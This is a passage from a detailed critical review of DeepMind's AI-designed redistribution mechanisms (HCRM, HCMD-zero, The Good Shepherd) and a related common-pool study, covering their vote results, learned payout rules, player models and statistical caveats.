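| All groups | 513 of 776 (66.1%) | 450 of 740 (60.8%) | 951 of 1,768 (53.8%) |

The published paper gives a different total for the liberal egalitarian rule, 951 of 1,744 votes, or 54.5%. It also states that 2,508 people took part in Experiment 2, although it reports 3,260 votes and each person had only one. In the breakdown by endowment, 740 players met the libertarian rule and 1,768 met the liberal egalitarian rule. These add up to 2,508, so the stated number seems to leave out the 776 who met the strict egalitarian rule. With them, Experiment 2 had 3,284 players. Adding the 756 from Experiment 1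 and the 736 from Experiment 3 gives 4,776, which is the paper's stated total for all three. The figure of 1,744 is therefore probably a slip, and HCRM's share against its closest rival was nearer 54% than 55%, which changes nothing important.

The four players in a group shared the same games, so their votes tend to agree, and a test that treats those votes as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. To allow for this, the researchers reshuffled the data 10,000 times, flipping votes at random while keeping the pattern of agreement within groups, and checked how often chance alone produced a lead as large as HCRM's. For all three rules, this happened in less than one in a thousand reshuffles.

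HCRM won more votes than the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of endowment. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule fell as endowments became more unequal. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone had 10 coins, and 54.5% in the moderately unequal groups, where the tail players had 6 or 8. In the most unequal groups, where they had 2 or 4, it won 47.4%, which Koster and colleagues describe as no reliable difference.

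HCRM led the liberal egalitarian rule by 134 votes overall, and 108 of these came from the groups with equal endowments. Across all the unequal groups it won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%, which is practically a tie. The study's main result is therefore weakest when some people start with more than others, which is the situation that makes redistribution a contested question.

The figure of 47.4% also combines two conditions. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, HCRM won 51.8% of the vote when the tail players had 4 coins, but only 43.5% when they had 2. The published test (P = 0.897) checked only whether HCRM did better than its rival, so it could not have detected that it did worse. If the 372 votes in the 2-coin condition had been independent 50-50 choices, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 1.3% of the time. But the votes were not independent, and picking out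 the worst of five conditions exaggerates the gap, so the evidence that people preferred the liberal egalitarian rule there is suggestive at most. The researchers do remark in the preprint that this rule is optimal at these endowments in simulations with virtual players, but that is hard to reconcile with their own simulated vote, in which HCRM won 51.3%.

When all endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay exactly the same, so the two entries in the 10-coin row are separate measurements of the same comparison. HCRM won 59.8% of the votes in one and 64.5% in the other, or 319 of 504 in total. This fairly solid win can't be due to HCRM compensating players for a poor start, because everyone started with the same endowment.

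#### Head players and tail players

Three out of four voters were tail players, so the totals mostly reflect their choices. The published paper shows the separate votes of head and tail players only as bars in a chart, but the totals in its text limit how those votes could have split. In unequal groups, HCRM won 397 of 612 votes against the strict egalitarian rule. Even if all 153 head players voted for HCRM, 244 of the 459 tail players (53%) must have done so too. A majority of the poorer players in these groups therefore preferred HCRM to an equal split of the fund.

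The same calculation doesn't settle the other two contests. In unequal groups, the tail players' support for HCRM was at least 48% against the libertarian rule, and between 35% and 68% against the liberal egalitarian rule. So the totals alone can't show whether rich and poor players disagreed about HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, which nearly tied overall. An exact count would require the human data that DeepMind released with the paper.

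### The rule HCRM learned

Koster and colleagues describe HCRM's policy as broadly liberal egalitarian. But while the liberal egalitarian rule sets payouts in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, HCRM returned almost nothing to players who gave less than roughly half of theirs.

The "roughly half" figure describes a pattern in the games people played, not a threshold that anyone wrote into the network. For each game, the researchers plotted one point for the head player and one for the average tail player, showing what each contributed and received.

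The rule can't be a fixed cut-off either, because HCRM has to pay out the whole fund each round. Suppose all four players have 10 coins and give 3. The network receives identical numbers for each player, so it gives them identical scores, and each gets a quarter of the fund, or 4.8 coins. All four make a profit despite giving well under half their coins. A player who gives little does badly under HCRM when the others give more, because the shares depend on how the players compare.

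A simple made-up rule with the same tendency makes this easier to see. Instead of dividing the fund in proportion to relative contributions, it divides the fund in proportion to their cubes. This cubed rule is not HCRM, whose shares come out of a trained network, but it has a similar steepness. Take a group in which everyone has 10 coins and three players give everything. The fourth player ends the round with these amounts:

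| Fourth player gives | Liberal egalitarian rule | Cubed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 coins | 10 | 10 |
| 5 coins | 13 | 7.2 |
| 10 coins | 16 | 16 |

A player who gives nothing gets nothing from the fund under either rule. The cubed rule is harsher only on the player who gives half, who gains 3 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule but loses 2.8 under the cubed rule. The difference goes to the three players who gave everything.

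Koster and colleagues think HCRM is popular because people in situations like this one want a mechanism that can punish free riders, and training in effect fitted HCRM to that preference. But the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules already pay a complete free rider nothing, while HCRM always pays slightly more than nothing because of the softmax at its output. HCRM adds a penalty for giving something but not much. Because the fund has a fixed size, this penalty is also a bonus for giving a lot. Koster and colleagues describe it that way in their summary for DeepMind's website, which says that the system especially rewarded the more generous players.

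The votes from the equal groups support a more limited version of the claim. In those groups, HCRM differs from the liberal egalitarian rule mainly in its steeper payouts, and it won clearly. Players seem to have liked either the steeper payouts themselves or their effects, such as a fuller fund. In unequal groups, HCRM may also treat the head player differently from the tail players. Because players voted between two complete rules, we can't tell from the votes which of these features led them to prefer HCRM.

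The summary also presents the use of relative contributions as something the system found purely by learning to win human votes. This needs qualifying, because the voting formula favoured a rule of this kind, and so did giving the network relative contributions that had already been calculated. The rule's steepness is a better candidate for a discovery, because the researchers searched a family of rules for a rival, and none of those rules had a threshold or anything like one.

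### How to read the heat maps

Because HCRM has no memory, the researchers could chart its behaviour by feeding it every possible combination of contributions. They published the results as heat maps, which they call beach plots, with one for each mechanism at each endowment level. The vertical axis shows the head player's relative contribution, and the horizontal axis shows the average relative contribution of the three tail players. Warm colours mean that more of the fund goes to the head player, and cold colours mean that more goes to the tail players.

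The familiar rules show what to look for. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and with all tail players giving the same, the head player gets the following share of the fund:

| Head player gives | Tail players give | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Cubed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 25% | 45% | 25% | 25% |
| all | half | 25% | 63% | 40% | 73% |
| half | all | 25% | 29% | 14% | 4% |
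| half | half | 25% | 45% | 25% | 25% |

The strict egalitarian map has the same colour everywhere, because contributions don't affect the shares. The libertarian map is warmer overall, since the head player has more coins to put in, but the contrast between head and tail players fades as the tail players' endowment rises. The liberal egalitarian map is identical at every level of endowment, because shares depend only on the fraction of endowment each player gives. The head player gets a quarter along the diagonal, where everyone gives the same fraction, and the colour changes gradually on either side. A steep rule such as the cubed one has the same colour on the diagonal but changes abruptly away from it, so a player who gives a slightly larger fraction than the others gets a much larger share of the fund.

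On HCRM's maps, how quickly the colours change shows how strongly the mechanism rewards the more generous side. The corner where everyone gives everything shows whether the head player gets more or less than a quarter of the fund for the same relative effort as the other players.

HCRM responds to four separate contributions, but the researchers averaged over the tail players to draw the maps in two dimensions. This loses no information for the liberal egalitarian rule, where the head player's share depends only on the tail players' total, but it can lose a lot for a steep rule. Suppose the head player gives everything and the tail players give half on average. Under the cubed rule, the head player gets 73% of the fund if each tail player gives exactly half, but only 47% if one gives everything, one gives half and one gives nothing. Both cases fall on the same point of the map. HCRM's maps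 show its average treatment of such cases, and they don't show how it divides money among the tail players.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues judged HCRM about as complex as the philosophers' rules it competed with. In the published paper, they concede that it is more complex but say it can still be put into words. That seems right for the general pattern, most of which fits in a sentence such as "you are paid for the fraction you give, and poorly if it is under half." But nobody could calculate their payout from that sentence, as they could from a description of any of the three familiar rules.

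The players saw neither the maps nor a description. After the vote, they rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than both the rational mechanism and the strict egalitarian rule. The researchers call the result for the egalitarian rule incongruous, and it is, because no rule is more predictable than an equal split. Players may have rated the mechanism they had just voted for highly on every question, or they may have meant that under HCRM they could see a connection between what they gave and what they got. The rating is weak evidence of whether they could have stated the rule. Koster and colleagues also point out that people may respond differently to a mechanism that someone explains to them than to one they learn by playing, and the study tested only learning by playing.

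### Why the head player might keep contributing

A mechanism that wants for money in the fund can't pay anyone well, and the head player has the most to put in. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the head player holds 10 of the group's 22 coins. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, this player does best by keeping them if the tail players give everything. The cubed rule changes the incentives, though not in every case. The table shows what the head player ends the round with:

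| Head player gives | Tail players give half: liberal egalitarian | Tail players give half: cubed | Tail players give all: liberal egalitarian | Tail players give all: cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 coins | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 coins | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 coins | 10.2 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

When the tail players hold back, a steep rule pays the head player a lot for outdoing them, so the tail players have a strong reason to catch up. If the head player gives everything and the tail players give half, each tail player ends the round with 4.3 coins under the cubed rule. A single tail player who switches to giving everything ends with 12.8. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the same switch raises that player's total only from 7.1 to 9.6.

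This fits the preprint's supplement, where Koster and colleagues say that HCRM strongly encourages head and tail players to outdo each other's contributions. A steep rule also penalizes giving only half. Many head players started by giving 5 of their 10 coins, and under that rule they would soon see the tail players do much better. Some might respond by giving more, although others might give up and keep everything.

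Steepness alone doesn't solve the problem once the tail players give all they have. Under both rules, the head player then ends with 8.8 coins after giving everything and 10 after giving nothing. But if all four players give everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins, which is enough to make everyone better off. Paying the head player just over 10 coins, or about 28.5% of the fund instead of 25%, would make giving everything more profitable than giving nothing. Each tail player would still get almost 8.4 coins, more than twice the endowment of 4. HCRM could learn to give the head player this larger share because it receives the endowments as input and got fewer simulated votes in training when contributions dwindled.

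This is how such a rule could work, but the evidence that it worked this way on real players is indirect. The most relevant result comes from Experiment 3, in which HCRM won 57.2% of the votes against the rational mechanism. In unequal groups, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players, the head player soon stopped contributing, and the group's surplus was lower than under HCRM. Koster and colleagues also report, from a plot with one point per game, that HCRM balanced surplus and equality favourably compared with its rivals. Neither result isolates the effect of steep payouts on the head player's contributions. Isolating it would require comparing two mechanisms that differ only in steepness.

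### HCRM against human referees

The alternatives so far were all formulas or networks. In Experiment 4, Koster and colleagues tested whether people could do better than the learned mechanism by dividing the fund themselves.

The researchers recruited 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game and trained them for 30 to 60 minutes. The trainees completed a tutorial, took a 14-question quiz about what the screens showed, and refereed three 10-round practice games with virtual players. After each one, they learned how many of the virtual players had voted for them. Before the real game, they took the quiz again, scoring 94.6% on average, and refereed another short practice game. They then divided the fund for real groups, round by round, on a screen that showed what each player had given, and earned £2 for each vote.

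The 244 new players played in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The researchers picked this condition because it poses a dilemma, in which the head player can contribute the most to the fund but the tail players have most of the votes. Groups in which the tail players had 2 coins were about as hard for HCRM, but those tail players could give only 0, 1 or 2 coins.

HCRM is a network that can decide instantly, so players might have favoured it over human referees simply for saving them time. The researchers therefore delayed its decisions by amounts drawn from the response times of people in a pilot. With these delays, HCRM took 40 seconds on average, longer than the human referees' 33. Faster referees did not win noticeably more or fewer votes than slower ones.

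HCRM won 62.4% of the votes according to the published paper, and 63.3% according to the preprint's main text. Some players dropped out, which left 219 votes from 61 games, as reported in the preprint's supplement. In the 43 games that all four players finished, HCRM won 62.2% of 172 votes. These figures are close enough that the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

The human referees divided the money more evenly than HCRM did and were less willing to give the head player a very small share. They also responded less to what the tail players gave, so a tail player who put in all 4 coins gained less by it than under HCRM. Koster and colleagues conclude that the referees lost votes because they didn't reward the tail players enough for giving generously out of the little they had. The payouts fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Human referees may also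 have been less consistent from one round to the next, and players may have disliked that.

The human referees could remember who had held back in earlier rounds, which HCRM could not, but they had only three full practice games, whereas HCRM refereed about 5 million in its final training run. The researchers reply that people are still strong opponents because they bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. That is reasonable if the question is whether ordinary people can match HCRM after an hour's practice. It doesn't show that no human-made rule could, and Experiment 2 suggests that one could. At the same endowments, the liberal egalitarian rule won 48.2% of the votes against HCRM, whereas the human referees won less than 38%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different players, but a referee who worked out the liberal egalitarian payouts on a calculator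 would probably have come close to a tie.

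## Can such a mechanism be learned without human data or a hand-picked rival?

A mechanism can learn without a hand-picked rival, at least in the public investment game. *HCMD-zero* trained a mechanism only against copies of itself, and the resulting rule was much like HCRM's and did about as well against the liberal egalitarian rule. Learning without human data is harder. When Koster and colleagues replaced the virtual players with simulated players who pursue their own earnings, real people preferred HCRM to the resulting mechanism, although not when everyone had the same endowment.

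### Training with rational players

If people simply learn to maximise their earnings, researchers could program that behaviour instead of recording people playing. In Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues tested this idea with the rational mechanism, a network trained like HCRM but with rational players in place of the virtual players.

In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues give each rational player a number $g_i$, called generosity, which fixes what the player contributes:

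$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1+\exp(-g_i)}.$$

After each round, the player shifts this number in the direction that would have raised that round's earnings:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\,[\,y_i + e_i - c_i\,].$$

The learning rate $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the shift and varies between players. Starting generosity is random with an average of 0, and a player who starts at 0 gives half the endowment. Rational players know exactly how the mechanism pays out, assume the others won't change what they give, and consider only the current round.

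Under the strict egalitarian rule, every coin given costs the giver 0.6 of a coin, so generosity falls. If we count coins in tens, as the researchers do for their other networks, a player with 10 coins, a starting generosity of 0 and the average learning rate of 3 gives 5 coins in the first round, 3.9 in the second and about 0.7 in the tenth.

These players are "rational" only in a limited sense, because they only compare what they give with giving slightly more or slightly less. This can mislead them under the made-up cubed rule, which divides the fund in proportion to the cubes of relative contributions. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and all four players give the same fraction. Whatever the fraction, giving slightly more raises the head player's holding by about 1.4 coins per extra coin given. A simulated head player therefore keeps giving more until all 10 coins are in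 the fund, and ends the round with 8.8 coins, when keeping everything would have left 10. A person can find that out by trying it once. A mechanism trained on players like these can pay the head player badly without losing the contributions. This may be how the rational mechanism learned to do so, though nobody has tested this explanation.

The rational mechanism still relied on some human data. Rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, and the researchers had based that formula on pilot votes. The mechanism did not use data on how people contribute.

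In the experiment, 736 new participants played under both mechanisms and voted. HCRM won 421 votes, or 57.2%. The preprint breaks them down by endowment:

| Each tail player's endowment | Votes for HCRM against the rational mechanism |
|---|---|
| 2 coins | 82 of 148 (55.4%) |
| 4 coins | 74 of 144 (51.4%) |
| 6 coins | 96 of 144 (66.7%) |
| 8 coins | 98 of 152 (64.5%) |
| 10 coins | 71 of 148 (48.0%) |

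In unequal groups, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players, which looked like a good way to win an election because they had three of the four votes. Once the head player stopped contributing, however, there was less for everyone.

This does not seem to be the whole story. If it were, the rational mechanism should have lost most heavily where the tail players had 2 coins, because the head player then holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. Instead, 92 votes of HCRM's overall lead of 106 came from the groups in which the tail players had 6 or 8 coins. Where they had 2 or 4, HCRM won 53.4% of the votes, and chance would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time even if all the votes had been independent. HCRM also struggled against the liberal egalitarian rule in those groups, so its small lead may reflect its own weakness there as much as the rational mechanism's strength.

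With equal endowments, the two mechanisms tied. Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts with the same amount. The two networks may also have learned similar rules for these groups, since there is no poorer majority whose votes a rule could gain. In Experiment 2, HCRM won 63% of the votes against proportional payment in equal groups. A mechanism that ties with HCRM in those groups would probably beat proportional payment too, so a popular rule for equal groups may not require any data on how people contribute.

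The experiment suggests that one model of self-interested players was a poor substitute for human data when endowments were unequal. Koster and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that human data may be crucial for this kind of design. They compared several settings for the learning rate and starting generosity, but judged them by how well the mechanisms worked with other simulated rational players, not with people.

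### Votes between two copies of the same rule

HCMD-zero keeps the human data but drops two things that the researchers had chosen by hand for HCRM, the rival rule and the voting formula. Its seven developers had all worked on HCRM, and they presented *HCMD-zero* as a workshop poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022. Training starts from a random mechanism and repeats four steps:

1. A new group of four people plays 10 rounds under the current mechanism and 10 more under an identical copy. Each player votes for the game he or she preferred.
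2. The researchers refit two models to all the data collected so far, one that predicts contributions and one that predicts votes.
3. Two copies of the mechanism compete for the votes of simulated players, and the computer adjusts the mechanism to win more of them.
4. The new version faces all the earlier ones in simulated elections. If it still gains noticeably, the researchers recruit new groups and start again.

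Votes between two identical rules are still useful because the two games never play out identically. One player might be cautious in the first game and give freely in the second, so that the fund is fuller and everybody earns more. If the players then vote for the second game, the vote model learns that people like games with higher payouts. The votes show which outcomes people like, and the computer has to work out which rule produces them. These training votes couldn't affect which rule came next, since both candidates were the same, but the players understood that the mechanism changed between games.

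The vote model describes each game with 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of all four players in each of the 10 rounds. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. It then converts the difference between the two games' scores into the chance of a vote, using the same kind of S-shaped curve that the researchers used for HCRM.

HCRM's formula used only the voter's own payout relative to their endowment. HCMD-zero's voter model can also use what the other players gave and received, but it is a weighted sum, so it can't divide a payout by an endowment. If the inputs are in coins, as the description suggests, an extra coin adds the same amount to a head player's score as to a tail player's.

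Self-play works even though two identical copies tie on average, because the computer can still calculate which small change to one copy would win it more than half the votes against the other. Both sides then use the improved version, and the process repeats. An early copy may be easy to beat, but the opponent improves along with the mechanism, so nobody has to supply a strong rule at the start.

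The process stopped after seven rounds of data collection, when later versions were no longer much better than earlier ones. Training involved 414 groups, or 1,656 people. The researchers count 1,242 games, against 4,809 for HCRM, and describe this as about a quarter of the data. The reduction is smaller if only complete games count, since all four players finished in only 2,491 of HCRM's games. The 1,242 games also amount to three per group, although the training procedure uses only the two games before the vote.

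### A similar rule and a similar margin

The researchers then tested the final mechanism on new people against the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 54.3% of the votes (p < 0.06). If the two rules were equally popular, chance would produce a result at least this strong nearly 6% of the time. This misses the usual 5% threshold, so the abstract's statement that people preferred the mechanism is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The 2025 review by Tacchetti and colleagues goes further and describes the mechanism as more popular than strong baseline policies, although it faced only one rival in the election.

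HCRM had won almost the same share of votes, 53.8%, against the same rule. Its result was clearly significant, probably because many more people voted. The new mechanism won at least half the votes at every level of endowment, whereas HCRM had won only 43.5% when the tail players had 2 coins. That difference is weak evidence that the new mechanism is better, because the two learned mechanisms were not put to a vote against each other and the new mechanism's overall result is uncertain. People contributed about as much under the new mechanism as under the liberal egalitarian rule, and the two balanced productivity against inequality in about the same way.

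The rules are stronger evidence that the hand-picked rival was unnecessary. Over the seven rounds, the mechanism's heat maps grew more similar to HCRM's. In one example, the tail players have 8 coins and give 2, while the head player gives nothing. The fourth-round version still paid the head player about 17% of the fund, and the seventh-round version paid 6.1%. The area of the map where low contributions earn very little also grew, and the researchers interpret the final rule as treating contributions below a threshold as free riding.

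HCMD-zero learned steep payouts similar to HCRM's without training against the liberal egalitarian rule, so it is now less likely that HCRM learned them only because they beat that rule. HCMD-zero also learned from data how people vote instead of using a formula based on relative payout, so the result doesn't seem to depend on that formula either. The replication is not fully independent, because the same research group used the same game, the same endowments and a similar network. It is also unclear whether the network had to discover that relative contributions matter, because *HCMD-zero* lists contributions among the network's inputs in one passage and contributions as fractions of the endowment in another.

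### Training on players who learn

Another 2022 method from DeepMind trains a mechanism without human data, using two nested loops. *The Good Shepherd* is based on the observation that people adapt to whatever rule they are under, so a designer should judge a rule by what happens while people adapt to it.

In the inner loop, the mechanism stays fixed. Four simulated players start with random contributions, and each takes 10 steps towards higher earnings, much as the rational players do. The outer loop adds up the players' welfare over all 10 steps and adjusts the mechanism to raise that total. Then a fresh set of players starts from scratch. In symbols, if $\theta_m$ stands for the mechanism's parameters, $\gamma$ for the size of its adjustments and $R_m^{(t)}$ for the players' average earnings at step $t$, the outer loop makes the change

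$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m + \gamma\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_m}\sum_{t=1}^{10} R_m^{(t)}.$$

The computer traces how a change in the mechanism affects each step of the players' learning. If the mechanism pays slightly more for contributions at the first step, the players give slightly more at the second, and so on to the tenth. The researchers adjusted the mechanism 5,000 times in this way. They also describe a version for cases in which the computer has no access to the players' inner workings. It tries many slightly altered mechanisms and moves towards those that did well. They tested this version in simple two-player games, but not in the common-fund game.

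Maximizing welfare is a simpler problem than winning votes. If the endowments add up to $E$ coins and the players give $C$ of them, the group ends the round with $E - C + 1.6\,C = E + 0.6\,C$, so how the mechanism divides the fund matters only if it changes how much players give. The libertarian rule already makes giving everything each player's best choice, so a learned mechanism can beat it only by getting players to give sooner. It might do this by paying a premium for larger contributions. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly suggest that HCRM rewards generosity so strongly in equal groups because players don't know the rule beforehand, and a large reward presumably helps them learn faster that giving earns them more.

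The researchers tested the trained mechanism on people in 236 groups, with endowments in the proportions 10, 5, 4 and 3. Each group first played under an equal split and then under two of five mechanisms. These were the learned one, the three familiar rules and one that divided the fund at random. The learned mechanism produced the highest welfare with both simulated players and people.

However, the human result is weak evidence. As in HCRM's pilot games, a program contributed at random in place of people who dropped out. These random responses made up 39% of the total. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, but many groups were still only partly human. They present the comparison as a graph with error bars, without a significance test, and claim only that the mechanism survived a basic transfer to people.

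These results are consistent with Experiment 3. Both studies trained a mechanism on simulated players who move towards higher earnings, but *The Good Shepherd* measured welfare and Experiment 3 measured votes. To raise welfare, the mechanism only has to encourage giving, and a reward for giving is likely to work on people even if they learn faster or slower than the simulated players. To win votes, the rational mechanism had to move money from the head player to the tail players without driving the head player away. That requires an accurate estimate of how much a real head player will tolerate, and a mistake can drain the fund. *The Good Shepherd* reports no votes, so its mechanism might have raised welfare and still lost an election.

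### The circularity problem

Good player models require data from people who have played under the mechanism the models are meant to help design. HCMD-zero reports some measurements of how much this circularity matters.

After training, the researchers tested the player models from all seven rounds on the data from every round. Each model's predictions got worse on data from later rounds, when people were playing under newer versions of the mechanism. On the fourth round's contributions, for example, the second round's model had a prediction error 23.3% higher than the fourth round's own model, and the third round's model had one 13.8% higher. The researchers take this as evidence that people changed their behaviour as the mechanism changed.

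That is probably right, but the size of the change can't be determined from the numbers. Each model trained on all the data collected up to its round, so later models had more to learn from. The researchers also used a larger contribution network from the fourth round on, and the fourth model was tested on data it had trained on. All three differences would make the older models look worse even if people had behaved the same throughout.

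HCMD-zero deals with the problem by training the mechanism in short steps. The researchers allowed only 2,000 updates between rounds of data collection, to keep the mechanism close to conditions in which the player models were accurate. Longer steps would have needed fewer rounds of paid participants but relied more on guesswork. In the last round, they allowed 10,000 updates, so the final mechanism trained for longer without new data than any earlier version. Its only test with real people was the election against the liberal egalitarian rule. The decision to stop after seven rounds also relied on simulated votes.

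*The Good Shepherd* uses nested loops to solve a related problem. If a mechanism and its players learn at similar speeds, the mechanism is always adapting to how the players used to behave. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. The nested loops avoid this by letting the players learn before adjusting the mechanism, but this works only in a simulation, where new players are easy to create. The designer also has to assume how people learn, and Experiment 3 shows that such an assumption can fail when endowments are unequal.

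Neither kind of player model can be relied on to predict how people will behave under a new rule. Models that imitate people can miss sudden changes in a group's behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people wanted until enough others had one. Models based on people's goals could in principle predict such a change, but those goals are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Simulated players built from language models might also respond to an unfamiliar rule differently from people.

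Collecting more human data can also harm the people who provide it. HCMD-zero's first participants played under a random mechanism, which is harmless in a game for small sums but would not be with real taxes or benefits. The researchers say that their method suits only situations where it is safe to try unfinished rules, and they suggest starting from a mechanism trained in simulation. Tacchetti and colleagues likewise propose starting from a rule that would be optimal for rational players and then refining it with human data. Judging by Experiment 3, that should work best when endowments are equal. In unequal groups, the starting rule could drive the head player away, and the first human data would then show how people behave after a collapse.

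### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods address parts of this problem, but none solves it for votes over a shared fund. Koster and colleagues' 2025 DeepMind study of a shared resource still began by training networks to imitate people.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, combine real and simulated experience more closely than HCMD-zero does. In each cycle, the current mechanism first collects data from the real population. A model then infers hidden traits of the individuals, such as their skills or preferences, from each complete record and uses them to predict how those individuals will respond to the mechanism. A second model learns to infer the same traits from an unfinished record, so that the mechanism can adapt while people are still acting. Finally, the mechanism trains on a mixture of real and simulated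 records.

This could help with redistribution because some head players give everything and others nothing, and a mechanism that recognised them early could treat them differently. But it would need the memory that Koster and colleagues deliberately withheld from HCRM, and would lose the simplicity and privacy they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three tasks: choosing sites for facilities, arranging workers into teams, and setting taxes in the simulated economy of the AI Economist. The tax task comes closest to the circularity problem because the simulated workers keep learning while the tax policy changes. On that task, the method produced more equality than a standard reinforcement learning method that learns no model of the workers, with about the same productivity. However, the "real" population was a computer program in all three tasks, and the goal was to improve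 welfare rather than to win votes.

*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) uses nested loops differently. Its outer loop learns a mechanism that maximises the participants' total reward while ensuring that none of them can gain by departing from the behaviour it recommends. The inner loops train each participant to look for the most rewarding departure. This addresses a danger that Tacchetti and colleagues raise, that a participant could learn to exploit a mechanism that works well with ordinary players. But the method still assumes that participants pursue their own rewards, so it doesn't protect against the kind of error that may have made the rational mechanism fail.

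*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) deals with people whose answers change depending on what an AI system shows them. The method first learns from existing records how people respond to different signals. It can then adapt to a new goal, or to a new cost of consulting a person, without more data or retraining. Applied to redistribution, it would learn once how people respond to payouts and reuse that model for many objectives. But a model can learn from such records only about rules similar to those people have already experienced, and a vote-winning mechanism may be unlike any of them.

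## Do people prefer the mechanism that makes them richest?

People do not always prefer the mechanism that makes them richest, according to the study that comes closest to testing this, a 2025 common-pool study by Koster and colleagues. The researchers trained a network to maximise the players' total earnings. The network made groups somewhat richer than a simple rule did, but players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better to play under again. However, the researchers had explained the simple rule to the people who played under it, while they told the network's players only what the network was meant to achieve.

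### A pool that can run dry

The public investment game gives every player a new endowment each round regardless of earlier results, but in the common-pool game, four players depend on one pool, which starts at 200 coins. Each round, the mechanism offers each player some of the pool, and the player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned coins grow by 40% and go back into the pool. The pool can never hold more than 200 coins, and once it is empty it stays empty. Surplus here means the total number of coins the four players keep during the game.

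If the mechanism offers the whole pool, the pool stays the same size when the players together return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%. Starting from a full pool, they can then keep 57 coins a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If all four keep everything in the first round, they share 200 coins and the game ends.

A single player can still gain by keeping more. Suppose the mechanism offers everyone 50 coins and three players return 71%. The fourth player keeps about 14 coins by doing the same, or all 50 by returning nothing. If the fourth returns nothing, the pool falls to 150 and an equal split cuts everyone's next offer from 50 to 37.5 coins, so the other three bear most of the loss.

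Each game in the first three experiments lasted 40 rounds. Players didn't know the number, and their bonus depended on their average earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to plan to take more for themselves near the end.

Koster and colleagues compared three rules from one family. All players get the same offer in the first round. After that, player $i$'s offer in round $t$ is

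$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}},$$

where $R_t$ is the size of the pool, $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player returned in the previous round, and $w$ is the weight on equal shares. (It is a different $w$ from the one in the rules that competed to be HCRM's rival.) The equal rule has $w = 1$, the proportional rule $w = 0$, and the mixed rule $w = 0.5$.

A sample screen in the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, shows a first round in which each player gets 50 coins and the four return 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 coins grow to 58.8. The next offers would be:

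| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 14 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Next offer, equal rule | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Next offer, mixed rule | 17.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Next offer, proportional rule | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 39.2 |

Under the proportional rule, players 1 and 4 each get back exactly 1.4 times what they returned. This holds whenever the pool is below its limit, so the proportional rule is in effect the libertarian rule with a growth factor of 1.4, and each player's offers depend only on what that player returns. A player who keeps 29% of each offer gets the same offer again. A player who keeps 40% gets offers that shrink by 16% a round, from 50 coins to about 9 after ten rounds. A player who returns nothing in any round gets no offers after that.

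### The agent against three simple rules

The researchers call their network the RL agent, after reinforcement learning. They trained it much as they had trained HCRM, with virtual players based on 537 recorded games, but rewarded it for total earnings instead of votes. Unlike HCRM, the agent receives the pool size as an input, can leave coins in the pool, and has a memory of earlier rounds.

In Experiment 1, 640 new players formed 160 groups, 40 under each of the three rules and 40 under the agent. Nobody explained the mechanisms to the players.

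| | Equal | Mixed | Proportional | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of earnings | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |
| Games with at least one player active at round 40 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Games with all four active at round 40 | 5% | 30% | 0% | probably 55% |

Groups under the agent earned the most. Koster and colleagues report that these groups' surplus was about 150% higher than that of groups under the proportional rule, which came second. But groups varied a lot. The reported test statistic (z = 3.25) implies that, across all possible pairs of one group under each rule, the agent's group earned more in about 71%.

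The equal and mixed rules had low Gini coefficients mainly because everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, several players typically dropped out early and the rest kept the pool going. In surviving games, higher earnings correlated with more inequality under the proportional rule but with less under the agent (r = −0.5), although the researchers had not trained the agent to value equality.

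The last figure in the table is uncertain. The paper reports that 65% of the agent's games survived and that 55% "of these" still had all four players. The 55% probably refers to all 40 games, because 55% of 40 is exactly 22, whereas 55% of the 26 surviving games isn't a whole number. If the paper's wording is right, only about 14 of the agent's games ended with all four players still included, hardly more than the mixed rule's 12. The agent's clear advantage over the mixed rule was in earnings. Averaged over the whole game, it did not keep significantly more players active.

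### Brief exclusion, and equality when the pool is full

The agent's offers were unequal when the pool was low and became more equal as it filled up. When players returned little or nothing, the agent often stopped making them offers, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a fairly large offer. The proportional rule also stops making offers to players who return nothing, but it never starts again.

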